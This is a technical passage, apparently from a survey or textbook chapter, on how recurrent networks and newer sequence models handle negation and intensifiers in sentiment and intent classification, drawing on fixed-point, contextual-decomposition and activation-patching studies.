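Real reviews don't come with a list of modifier words. The toy language suggested a way to find them: after a modifier, the network should respond differently to other words. The input Jacobian estimates the response to every word at once, so a modifier is a word that changes this matrix. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo placed their Yelp GRU at a fixed point $h^*$, had it read one word to reach the state $h^{\text{mod}}$, and computed

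$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)$$

For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured the size of the change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They counted a word as a modifier if the norm was above 0.1. This threshold was arbitrary, but the results did not depend much on it. Because the input Jacobian leaves out drift, simple forgetting can't produce a change here, whereas it could for "though" in the earlier Yelp case study.

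The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as hoped, but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". A word can probably make the list just by moving the state a long way, since this changes the gates and brings some units closer to their limits. The norm also counts changes that don't affect the logit, so a high value doesn't show what kind of modifier a word is.

To find that out, the researchers calculated how each modifier changed the effect of their 200 probe words, half positive and half negative, on the logit. For a probe word $x$, the change is

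$$w \cdot \Delta J^{\text{inp}} x$$

They called the list of 200 changes the modifier's "barcode". The values for "the" were all close to zero. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative. "Not" made positive words less positive and strongly shifted negative words in the positive direction.

A barcode shows changes in words' effects, so a value can have the right sign even if the network fails to reverse a word's effect. If "good" normally raises the logit by 1 and its barcode value after "not" is −0.6, then "good" still raises the logit by 0.4 in "not good".

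### A plane beside the line

After a modifier word, the GRU's state is off the line attractor. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected these states and applied PCA, keeping the components perpendicular to the line. Two components captured 96.2% of the variance, so the modifiers mostly move the state within a plane. Negators such as "not" and "never" were on one side of the plane, and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" were on the other.

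The state then returned to the line over the next 5 to 10 words. Displacements along the first component had an average time constant of 2.6 words, and those along the second had one of 4.3 words:

| Words after the modifier | Left in first component | Left in second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

The researchers concluded in one place that modifiers affect "tens of tokens" and in another that the effects last a few words. The second description fits these numbers better. In grammar, how far "not" reaches depends on the structure of the sentence, and its reach normally ends at a full stop. The example responses came from runs with only padding (blank filler tokens) after the modifier, so they don't show whether punctuation brings the GRU's state back to the line sooner.

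The two components had similar barcodes, so they probably differ mainly in speed. "Stars" was an exception, because only the faster component changed the word's effect much. "Zero" and "five" pushed the state only along the faster component, which makes sense because the number in "five stars" comes directly before the word it modifies.

To test whether the GRU depends on these directions, the researchers removed them from its state after every word. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. They also tested the short review "This movie is awesome. I like it." along with a negated and an intensified version. With the directions removed, all three had nearly the same running score. Positive and negative words still changed the score, but the modifiers had almost no effect.

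This test is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because it shows that the network uses these directions. However, it removed three dimensions, so it doesn't show that the plane alone is enough. The control was also weak. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions, three random directions usually contain very little of the state. A stricter control would remove other directions along which the state varies as much as it does along the three tested.

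A loss of about four points also leaves the GRU less accurate than a bag-of-words model. This may be because a bag-of-words model can give "not" its own negative weight, since the word is more common in complaints. A GRU that handles "not" mainly through the plane has less need for such a weight, so it would lose more accuracy when the plane is removed.

### "Not good", step by step

A network with just two numbers in its state can reproduce the mechanism. Let $L$ be the position along the line, which determines the logit, and let $S$ be the distance to the side. When the network reads a word $x$, it applies

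$$L_t = L_{t-1} + v_x + c_x S_{t-1} \qquad\qquad S_t = 0.8\,S_{t-1} + p_x$$

Here $v_x$ is the word's ordinary value, $c_x$ is how much a sideways displacement changes that value, and $p_x$ is how far the word pushes the state sideways. All three are zero for neutral words. The factor 0.8 gives a time constant of about 4.5 words. Suppose "not" has only a sideways push, $p = 1$, and "good" has $v = 1$ and $c = -1.5$.

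| Word | Change in $L$ | $L$ afterwards | $S$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| at | 0 | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| all | 0 | −0.5 | 0.51 |

"Not" leaves the logit unchanged but moves the state off the line. The network is therefore in a different state when it reads "good", which changes $L$ by −0.5 instead of +1. Then $S$ decays and the state drifts back to the line, but the −0.5 stays in the total.

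The negation weakens with distance. With one neutral word between "not" and "good", as in "not a good", "good" changes the total by −0.2. With two neutral words the change is +0.04, and with five it is +0.51. An intensifier can act along the same direction with the opposite sign. If "extremely" has $p = -1$, "good" raises the total by 2.5 in "extremely good".

Average displacements along the readout would be misleading for this network. "Not" would average zero and look neutral, while the criticism in "not good" would lower the average for "good". To discover what "not" does, a researcher would have to examine how displacements depend on the previous word.

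### A formula for the change

The product $c_x S_{t-1}$ is a small version of a formula that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted to the GRU:

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big[m^p \cdot (h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)\big]\, A^p$$

Each vector $m^p$ is a direction off the line, and the dot product measures how far the state has moved in that direction. The matrix $A^p$ holds the resulting change in the response to every word. The formula is bilinear because each added term is proportional to both this displacement and the word that follows.

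With one added term, the formula captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words. With two terms it captured 96%, and with three, 98%. The researchers calculated these percentages on the same modifiers they had used to fit the formula, so they measure how simple the changes are, not how well the formula would predict the effect of a new modifier.

Since $A^p$ has a separate column for each word, "not" doesn't have to multiply every value by −1. It could change "good" from +1 to −0.5 and "awesome" from +2 to −0.2, which would make "not awesome" a milder criticism than "not good". According to the researchers, earlier work on language also found that negation is better described as adding a shift than multiplying by a factor.

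The LSTM had similar modifiers, with a similar arrangement and barcodes, and the UGRNN gave comparable results. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace, and "not" before "awesome" or "awful" had little effect on its predictions. The researchers suspect this is because vanilla networks are hard to train, since in theory such a network could use the same mechanism.

### The first and last words

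Training adjusts the GRU's starting state along with its weights, and this state is far from the line attractor. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed a barcode for the starting state and found that it resembled the barcode for "extremely". The starting state also had a large component in the modifier plane, and this component faded as the network processed padding. The first few words of a review therefore affect the sentiment prediction more than the same words would in the middle.

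Removing this component from the starting state reduced accuracy by 0.17 percentage points (68 reviews) on the test set and 0.23 points (1,150 reviews) on the training set. Removing a random plane had no effect. The emphasis at the start therefore helps the network slightly. Because of this emphasis, scoring words with one-word reviews would exaggerate their weights in this GRU.

The last words also get extra weight, through a different mechanism. When the GRU reads a sentiment word, the logit moves further at first than it does in the long run. The extra part decays over about 50 words, mainly through two modes with time constants of 6.6 and 19.6 words. For example, suppose a word has a lasting effect of 0.6, plus 0.25 in the faster mode and 0.15 in the slower one. Its effect on the final logit then depends on how many words follow it:

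| Words after it | Effect on the final logit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.61 |

Projecting the two modes out of the state reduced or eliminated the extra effect for "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful". To test whether this effect matters for accuracy, the researchers added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review, which gives the temporary part time to decay. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points on the test set (a difference of 20 reviews) and 0.2 points on the training set (a difference of 1,000 reviews).

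The result on the test set could be due to chance. If the padding changed 400 predictions and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, a net difference of 20 reviews would be typical. The larger loss on the training set is clearer evidence that the network uses the effect, but some of that benefit may be specific to the reviews it was trained on.

The temporary part also causes errors in raw differences. In the example above, the word gets a score of 1.00 when the network reads it, but only 0.6 lasts. The neutral words after it get scores that add up to about −0.4. This happens even though the slowest mode barely decays, so a large time constant for that mode doesn't guarantee accurate raw differences along the readout.

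### Adding modifiers to a bag-of-words model

If these mechanisms explain the GRU's advantage, adding them to a bag-of-words model should close the gap. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built several such models. In simplified form, the logit is

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_{t} \big[\beta_{x_t} + s_t\, \beta'_{x_t}\big]$$

A word's ordinary weight is $\beta$, and a second weight, $\beta'$, applies only after a modifier. The strength $s_t$ sums the effects of earlier modifiers. A modifier $m$ that occurred $k$ words ago contributes $\alpha_m e^{-k/\tau_m}$, where the strength $\alpha_m$ and time constant $\tau_m$ are learned for each modifier. The researchers used 400 modifiers.

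A simpler version uses $\beta$ in both places instead of a second set of weights. A modifier then multiplies the contribution of every word after it by the same factor. Other versions also treat the beginning and end of the review as modifiers, and the end modifier acts on the words before it.

(The full version has three sets of second weights for the modifier words, to match the three terms of the bilinear formula. As the published equation stands, however, all three sets share the same strength $s_t$, so together they are equivalent to a single set.)

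| Model | Yelp | Share of the gap to the GRU closed | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 0% | 89.47% |
| With start and end | 93.99% | 19% | 89.57% |
| With start and end, second weights | 94.37% | 35% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers | 94.76% | 52% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, second weights | 95.40% | 81% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, start and end, second weights | 95.63% | 91% | 90.75% |
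| GRU | 95.84% | 100% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | | 91.59% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | | 89.43% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 90% of the gap. Adding two numbers for each of the 400 modifiers closes half of it. Giving words second weights adds 0.64 points, which supports the idea that "not" affects different words differently. Adding the start and end of the review to a model that already has modifiers gains only 0.23 points. This is close to the 0.22 points that the GRU lost on the test set in the two experiments on position, although the match may be a coincidence.

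The IMDB results are harder to interpret. The GRU beats word counting by only 0.16 points, or 40 of the 25,000 test reviews, so the full model has little difference to account for. The full model beats the GRU by 1.1 points but trails the LSTM by 0.8, so the LSTM may use something that the model lacks. The IMDB rankings also seem to depend on training details. In the 2019 results of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, all the models had lower accuracy on this dataset, and word counting beat all four networks.

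Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two models work the same way. Zhang and colleagues' phrase-counting classifier has no modifiers, yet its accuracy on their two-class Yelp set was 95.64%, almost the same as the full model's. Comparing predictions review by review would better test whether the extended model makes the same mistakes as the GRU. The main evidence about the GRU's mechanism comes from removing parts of its state.

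### Scoring a phrase and its interactions

In the two-number network, "not" and "good" together change the logit by −0.5, and there are several ways to divide this between them. Displacements give 0 to "not" and −0.5 to "good". Deleting the words one at a time gives an effect of −1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "good", which adds up to −2. A third option is to give each word its own value and score the combination separately:

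$$\underbrace{-0.5}_{\text{not good}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{not}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{good}} + \underbrace{(-1.5)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Murdoch and colleagues developed contextual decomposition to calculate scores of this third kind for an LSTM. The researcher chooses a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{in}} + h_t^{\text{out}}$$

The method splits the LSTM's hidden state and cell state into two parts each. One part comes from the phrase alone, and the other comes from the rest of the text, including any interaction between the phrase and its context. The phrase's score is its share of the final logit, $w \cdot h_T^{\text{in}}$, where $h_T^{\text{in}}$ is the phrase's part of the final hidden state.

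The difficulty is that an LSTM applies nonlinear functions to sums and then multiplies the results. Contextual decomposition handles the nonlinear functions by averaging over the possible orders of their inputs, as in the earlier tanh example. It then multiplies out the products and sorts the terms.

Suppose an input gate is at 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the gate's learned constant, 0.1 from the phrase and 0.1 from the context. The new material is 0.6, with 0.4 from the phrase and 0.2 from the context. The LSTM adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to its cell state. Of this, (0.5 + 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.24 is assigned to the phrase. The remaining 0.18 goes to the second part, including the 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 from multiplying the context's share of the gate by the phrase's share of the new material.

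Because of this sorting, the method can give "favorite" a positive score in "used to be my favorite". When "favorite" is scored alone, its interaction with "used to be" goes into the second part, but when all of "used to be my favorite" is scored, that interaction counts towards the phrase's score. Subtracting the scores of the phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase isolates the interaction.

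### What contextual decomposition found

Murdoch and colleagues tested their interaction scores on phrases from the Stanford training set that have fewer than ten words and begin with a negation. The scores clearly differed between phrases that negate something negative, such as "isn't a bad film", and phrases that negate something positive, such as "isn't very interesting". They were also among the most extreme of all interactions in short phrases. The LSTM had therefore learned to process negation, at least in phrases of this kind. Interaction scores computed by deleting words overlapped around zero for the two groups, so that method missed many negations.

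Contextual decomposition also did better than deletion on the Stanford reviews that contain a long passage of the opposite sentiment, such as one that praises an actress and then, after "but", complains about her choice of roles. It scored 0.74 for separating positive passages from negative ones, compared with 0.58 for deletion and 0.61 for gradient scores. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, scored 0.33 and labelled 87% of the positive passages as negative.

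The researchers also compared average vectors for interactions, as they did for single words. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". These vectors are a counterpart, for pairs of words, of the average displacements for single words. The evidence is again anecdotal.

Later studies found several weaknesses in contextual decomposition. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested it on arithmetic, where the correct scores are known. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. For addition, the scores matched the numbers almost perfectly. For subtraction, the scores should have a correlation of +1 with the first number and −1 with the second, but the averages over 50 networks were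 −0.26 and −0.50. Arras and colleagues suggested that the gates were close to their limits, where the method divides up a nonlinear function inaccurately.

Subtraction depends on order, as negation does, so this failure is a reason to be cautious about the negation results. The method did much better on real sentences, where deleting the words it rated most important reduced an LSTM's accuracy nearly as much as deleting the words chosen by direct deletion tests.

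Arras and colleagues also used a method that passes the final score backwards through the network and divides it among the words, with no separate term for interactions. By this measure, the negation mattered more than the positive word in pairs like "not good" that the network classified as negative. The negation got an average of 2.5 in favour of the negative class, and the positive word got 1.4 against it. In pairs like "very good", the intensifier mattered less than the positive word, with 1.1 in favour of the "very positive" class compared with 4.5.

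A second weakness is that contextual decomposition doesn't fully separate a phrase from its context. Jin, Wei and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) that the averaging step uses values from the surrounding words, so the score of "good" still changes from sentence to sentence. They replaced up to ten neighbouring words with 20 samples from a language model and averaged the results, much as average displacements do with real texts. For an LSTM on the Stanford sentences, this raised the correlation with human ratings of phrases from 0.47 to 0.57, though giving the LSTM the phrase by itself achieved 0.56.

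Which terms should count towards the phrase is also debatable. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argued that the original method loses relevant information by excluding all interactions with the context. In their version, when the context controls a gate and the phrase supplies what passes through it, the result counts towards the phrase. This would raise the phrase's score in the numerical example above from 0.24 to 0.28. For "not good", the score for "good" would include part of the negation. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things about the word.

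### Negation in transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of contextual decomposition for transformers to find the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. This takes seconds, while a standard method often takes hours. On three test tasks, its average score for identifying the components that researchers had previously found by hand was 97%, where 50% is chance.

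*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two open-weight transformer language models. The models' attention mechanism carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word. The middle layers then build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". To a lesser extent, the models also suppress the negated concept itself. Unlike the GRU, transformers don't carry one state from word to word, so "not" can't work by moving that state off a line. In both, though, adding up separate contributions from "not" and the next word doesn't explain the result.

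Negation also produces an average displacement in large language models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared a model's internal state at the end of a question with its state at the end of the negated question. In one middle layer, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, so negation shifted the state in a similar direction across questions. Subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. However, the mechanism is unreliable. The eight models they tested repeated their original answer to the negated question in 37–71% of the cases they had first answered correctly, and more often when their confidence in that answer was higher.

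## Tasks and networks where the account fails

The evidence for a line attractor comes from networks that classify whole reviews. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) ran the same search for fixed points on networks that classify short requests to a voice assistant by what the user wants. These networks were also accurate, but they found only a few isolated fixed points.

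### Requests as paths to separate regions

The requests came from SNIPS, a set of 14,484 sentences split about evenly among seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book. The networks were small, and most had 10 to 20 hidden units.

The hidden state starts at zero and, as a network reads "Play twenties on Groove Shark", moves outwards to a region where music requests end. In a GRU with 16 units, the seven end regions were on average 4.75 from the start and had an average radius of only 0.75. Each intent's readout vector pointed almost straight at that intent's region, with an average cosine of 0.95. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found the same pattern in vanilla RNNs and LSTMs.

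The other results would fit a network that adds up evidence for seven classes, but the number of dimensions does not. Seven unordered classes should fill a six-dimensional simplex, yet in many of the networks only four or five dimensions captured 95% of the variance. The number changed with the sizes of the embedding and hidden layers. The 95% cut-off can't explain the gap, because each dimension of a regular six-dimensional simplex would hold about 17% of the variance.

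More surprisingly, some of the fixed points were stable and others were saddle points, which attract the state from most directions but repel it along at least one. A saddle point usually lies on the boundary between the basins of two attractors, where a small push determines which one the state approaches.

| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
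| Vanilla RNN, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The 16-unit GRU had three attractors for seven intents, so at least four of its end regions had no attractor of their own. A network can classify requests of a few words without an attractor for each intent, because the state only needs to be in the right region when the request ends.

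These results don't rule out a slow surface on which the network stores evidence. On a slow ring like those Ságodi and colleagues found, a search for fixed points would also return only a few stable and unstable points. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know how fast the state moves between a saddle and an attractor, but the intent studies give no time constants. Their test for a fixed point was also stricter than the sentiment study's. In a network with 16 units, a state could move only about a third as far per step and still pass.

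### What a word's average can still show

Isolated attractors change what a displacement means. Take a network with one hidden unit and the rule

$$h_t = 1.5\,h_{t-1} - 0.5\,h_{t-1}^3 + x_t$$

With zero input, it has stable points at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0. Let 1 stand for "play music" and −1 for "rate a book". The network starts at 0 and reads "play", with a value of +0.2, followed by neutral words:

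| Word | State afterwards | Raw difference | Word-driven displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| play | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| neutral | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.43 | +0.14 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.61 | +0.18 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.80 | +0.19 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.94 | +0.14 | 0 |

"Play" decides the outcome, but its raw difference accounts for only about a fifth of the distance. The neutral words are credited with the rest because the network moves towards the attractor by itself. Unlike in a leaky network, the neutral words' scores have the same sign as the earlier evidence.

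A word's lasting effect also depends on when it comes, so no fixed weight can describe it. If a word with a value of −0.2 comes after the state has reached 1, the state drops to 0.8 and then returns to 1. Two such words immediately after "play" would take the state to −0.06, and it would end up at −1.

The average word-driven displacement still gives the direction in which a word pushes the hidden state, and its dot products with the readout vectors show which intents the word immediately favours. It can't show how much the word affects the final classification. To measure that, a researcher has to delete the word and run the network again.

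In the 2024 study, averages would also be hard to interpret for names. The networks' vocabulary contained only 1,000 of the 10,500 distinct words in the data, and all the others were treated as a single "unknown" word. Many song titles and place names therefore gave the network the same input, so any difference between their displacements came from the words before them.

### When one intent dominates

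For the 2026 extension, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues added ATIS, a collection of 5,871 questions from airline customers. Nearly 74% of them ask about flights. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of the test sentences correctly across 16 intents, though always answering "flight" would have scored 71%.

The researchers measured separation and alignment for each intent. Separation is a score from −1 to 1 for how distinct the intent's final states are from those of other intents. Alignment is the cosine between the centre of the intent's final states and its readout vector. The F1 score combines the share of the network's predictions of an intent that are correct with the share of that intent's sentences it finds.

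| Intent | Training sentences | Test sentences | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Distance | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Capacity | 16 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

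Meal requests ended in a dense central region with other rare intents. Aircraft questions also overlapped with neighbouring intents, but a well-aligned readout vector still identified most of them.

The flight-number result matters most for word displacements. The words moved the state to a fairly distinct region, but the readout vector did not point there, and the network recognised only two of the eight sentences. The displacements show that the network had learned to group the sentences, which a researcher would miss by looking only at each word's effect on the logit.

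Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the network did far better on capacity than on distance, even though capacity had fewer training examples. The two measures also miss some errors. The network found all three quantity questions but also labeled five other sentences as quantity, and both scores for quantity still look good. The individual figures are rough because there are so few test sentences for the rare intents and only one network in the table.

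### Random inputs that keep the state moving

A recurrent network can also compute without its state ever settling. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained vanilla RNNs to imitate processes that switch at random between a few hidden states, each of which produces outputs with its own probabilities. The simplest process had two hidden states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. The network's only input was fresh random noise, which it had to turn into outputs with the same statistics as those of the process.

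With noise, the trained network's state travelled around a closed loop, and stronger noise made the loop larger. Without input, however, the network settled at a single fixed point from any starting state, so analysing it with the method used on the sentiment networks would suggest that it had no lasting memory.

The loop for the two-state process had two slow regions, one for each typical output, where the state usually stayed for more than eight steps. Each region had a "kick-zone" beyond it, where a small push could send the state towards the other region. The crossing took less than two steps, and new noise hardly affected it once it had begun. The effect of the same noise therefore depended on where the state was.

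Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to two groups of three units, which they called "kick neurons". Two larger populations each added up the noise and excited one of these groups. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or removed the noise from the population that drove them, the state stayed trapped in its region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next region.

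An average of linear effects would miss this mechanism, because the noise is as often positive as negative and its linear effects cancel. The remaining effect comes from the nonlinearity of the network's units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's total is −0.1 before the noise arrives, noise of +0.3 gives an output of 0.2 and noise of −0.3 gives 0, so the average output is 0.1 although the average noise is zero. According to the researchers' analysis, such effects sustain the loop.

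We shouldn't expect sentiment networks to work this way, because this task rewards random switching, while a review classifier benefits from a steady total. The vanilla RNN that oscillated on Yelp would still be worth analyzing with the same method. The study also shows that fixed points found with zero input can miss a computation that happens only while the network is receiving input.

### Memories that are linear in the state

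Some current language models carry a memory from word to word, as RNNs do, but update it by a simpler rule. Mamba, the best known, is a "selective state-space model". Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update in one of its layers as

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t \qquad \text{where} \qquad \bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \quad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

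Here $x_t$ is the layer's current vector for the word. The layer computes the gate $\Delta_t$ and the vector $B_t$ from $x_t$, while $A$ holds fixed negative numbers from training. The old state appears only once, multiplied by $\bar A_t$, and no tanh follows. Starting from zero and applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \bar A_s\Big)\, \bar B_t x_t$$

The new material at each word depends only on $x_t$, whereas in a GRU it also depends on the old state. If we hold all the gates fixed and change the new material at one word, only that word's share changes, and the final state changes by the same amount. Input-switched affine networks have the same property.

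Real gates change with the text. Suppose that $A = -1$ for one entry of the state, that "good" adds 1 to it, and that ten words follow. If each of the ten has a gate of 0.01, the share of "good" at the end is 0.90. If one of them is "but", with a gate of 1.5, the share is only 0.20. The division is exact in both texts, but the share of "good" depends on the words that come after it.

The same gate controls both writing and forgetting, so a word that writes strongly also tends to erase what was stored before. A running total would need entries where $A$ is close to zero. With $A = -0.01$, even a gate of 1.5 keeps 98.5% of the old contents.

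RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, stores its memory as a matrix. *DREAMSTATE* (2026) gives an update rule in which each word multiplies the old memory by its own matrix and then adds new material. The rule is still linear in the memory, so the memory again splits exactly into one share per word. The multiplication can also weaken one direction of the memory more than the others, so a later word could erase one kind of earlier evidence and leave the rest.

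### From one layer to a whole model

This division is harder in a complete Mamba model, partly because each layer mixes a word with the few words before it and applies a nonlinear function called SiLU before updating the memory. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) approximate the split by applying SiLU to each word's part of the mixture separately. When they removed this SiLU and retrained the model, the split within each layer became exact, and performance on the task stayed similar.

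The approximate version was tested on a copying task, where the correct source of each output is known. For Mamba-2, its best scores separated the right source words from the others with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier method that treats the memory as a form of attention reached 0.79. For the original Mamba, the gap was smaller (0.88 against 0.84).

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, divided a Mamba-based video classifier's verdicts among pieces of the video. The shares are exact within each layer's memory but approximate for the logit, because later layers transform what earlier layers produce. The classifier also rescales its final vector to a standard length just before the readout. A contribution that only lengthens the vector therefore leaves the logit unchanged, but a plain dot product with the readout vector would still count it.

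Depth also makes the gates depend on earlier words, because the vectors in later layers already contain context. Yarden and colleagues studied this in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A prompt named a person, and the model then had to find that person's number in a phone book. Putting a marker word before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

They then copied the gate values for about ten tokens of the target number from the marked prompt into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt, and the reverse swap removed the marker's benefit. Without the marker, information about which entry mattered took nearly ten layers to build up in the word vectors and several more to affect the gates, often after the layers that needed to store the number. A word's share of the memory can thus be small because information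 about its relevance reached the gates too late.

### Sentiment in Mamba's memory

Direct measurements of how sentiment builds up word by word in Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM (a modern relative of the LSTM) are scarce. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) notes that the broader topic of how token representations move in selective state-space models has received little attention. The nearest evidence comes from *Lost in State Space*, in which Wagh and Singh (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of a 130-million-weight Mamba model without changing the model itself.

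On the two-class Stanford sentences, classifying from the memory after the last word gave 79.0% accuracy, and classifying from the average of the model's outputs over all the words gave 84.4%. On IMDB, the averaged outputs gave 87.2%. Each figure comes from a single run. If the final memory held a sentiment total that was easy to read, classifying from it should have given more than 79.0% on the Stanford sentences, though the researchers averaged groups of 16 numbers before classifying and may have lost information that way.

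Wagh and Singh also found that the memories for unrelated sentences pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.9999. They concluded that the memory had collapsed, but nearly parallel vectors can still carry distinct information. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet their second number separates them. The 79% accuracy shows that some sentiment information survived. Displacements would suit this model well, because subtracting one state from the next removes any large part they share.

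### Transformers

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, so subtracting one word's vector from the next compares the two words but does not measure the effect of either. Researchers instead use activation patching, in which they copy an internal vector from one version of a sentence into another and measure how the output changes.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used patching to study sentiment in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The effect of a sentiment word varied little between contexts in the first four layers (average variability 0.038) and more in the other eight (0.356). Simple negation had its strongest effect in the last layer. The early layers thus provide something like a fixed weight per word, which later layers adjust. Part of this pattern comes from the method, however, because patching the first layer at a word's position is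 almost the same as replacing the word in the text.

The adjustment can be indirect. Yoon and colleagues found that "not" first changed the vectors of other words in a question, such as "the capital of", and these then affected the final position in later layers. "Not" had little direct effect on the final position.

Positive and negative evidence may be processed in different places. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", with "rejected" in the negative version. In three small models, the effect of bad news peaked 14–27% of the way through the layers, and the effect of good news peaked at 53–66%. The Yelp LSTM, by contrast, stored both along one line. Venkatesh's score compares words like "congratulations" with a list that includes "okay", "noted" and "received", so it partly measures the difference between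 warm and neutral words.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports the clearest departure from counting. The correct belief in this task could take five values, but the models' internal belief took only three: positive, negative, and zero when the evidence conflicted. The internal belief reflected the direction of the evidence but not the amount. This may be because attention weights add up to 1, so attention computes an average, and three equally positive words have the same average as one.

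Transformers can still update a graded belief as they process a text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a transformer on text whose style depended on a hidden variable with eight possible states. A linear formula applied to the model's vector at each word recovered a noisy version of the probabilities an ideal observer would give the eight states at that point. The transformer computes this belief by attending to the earlier words again at each position.
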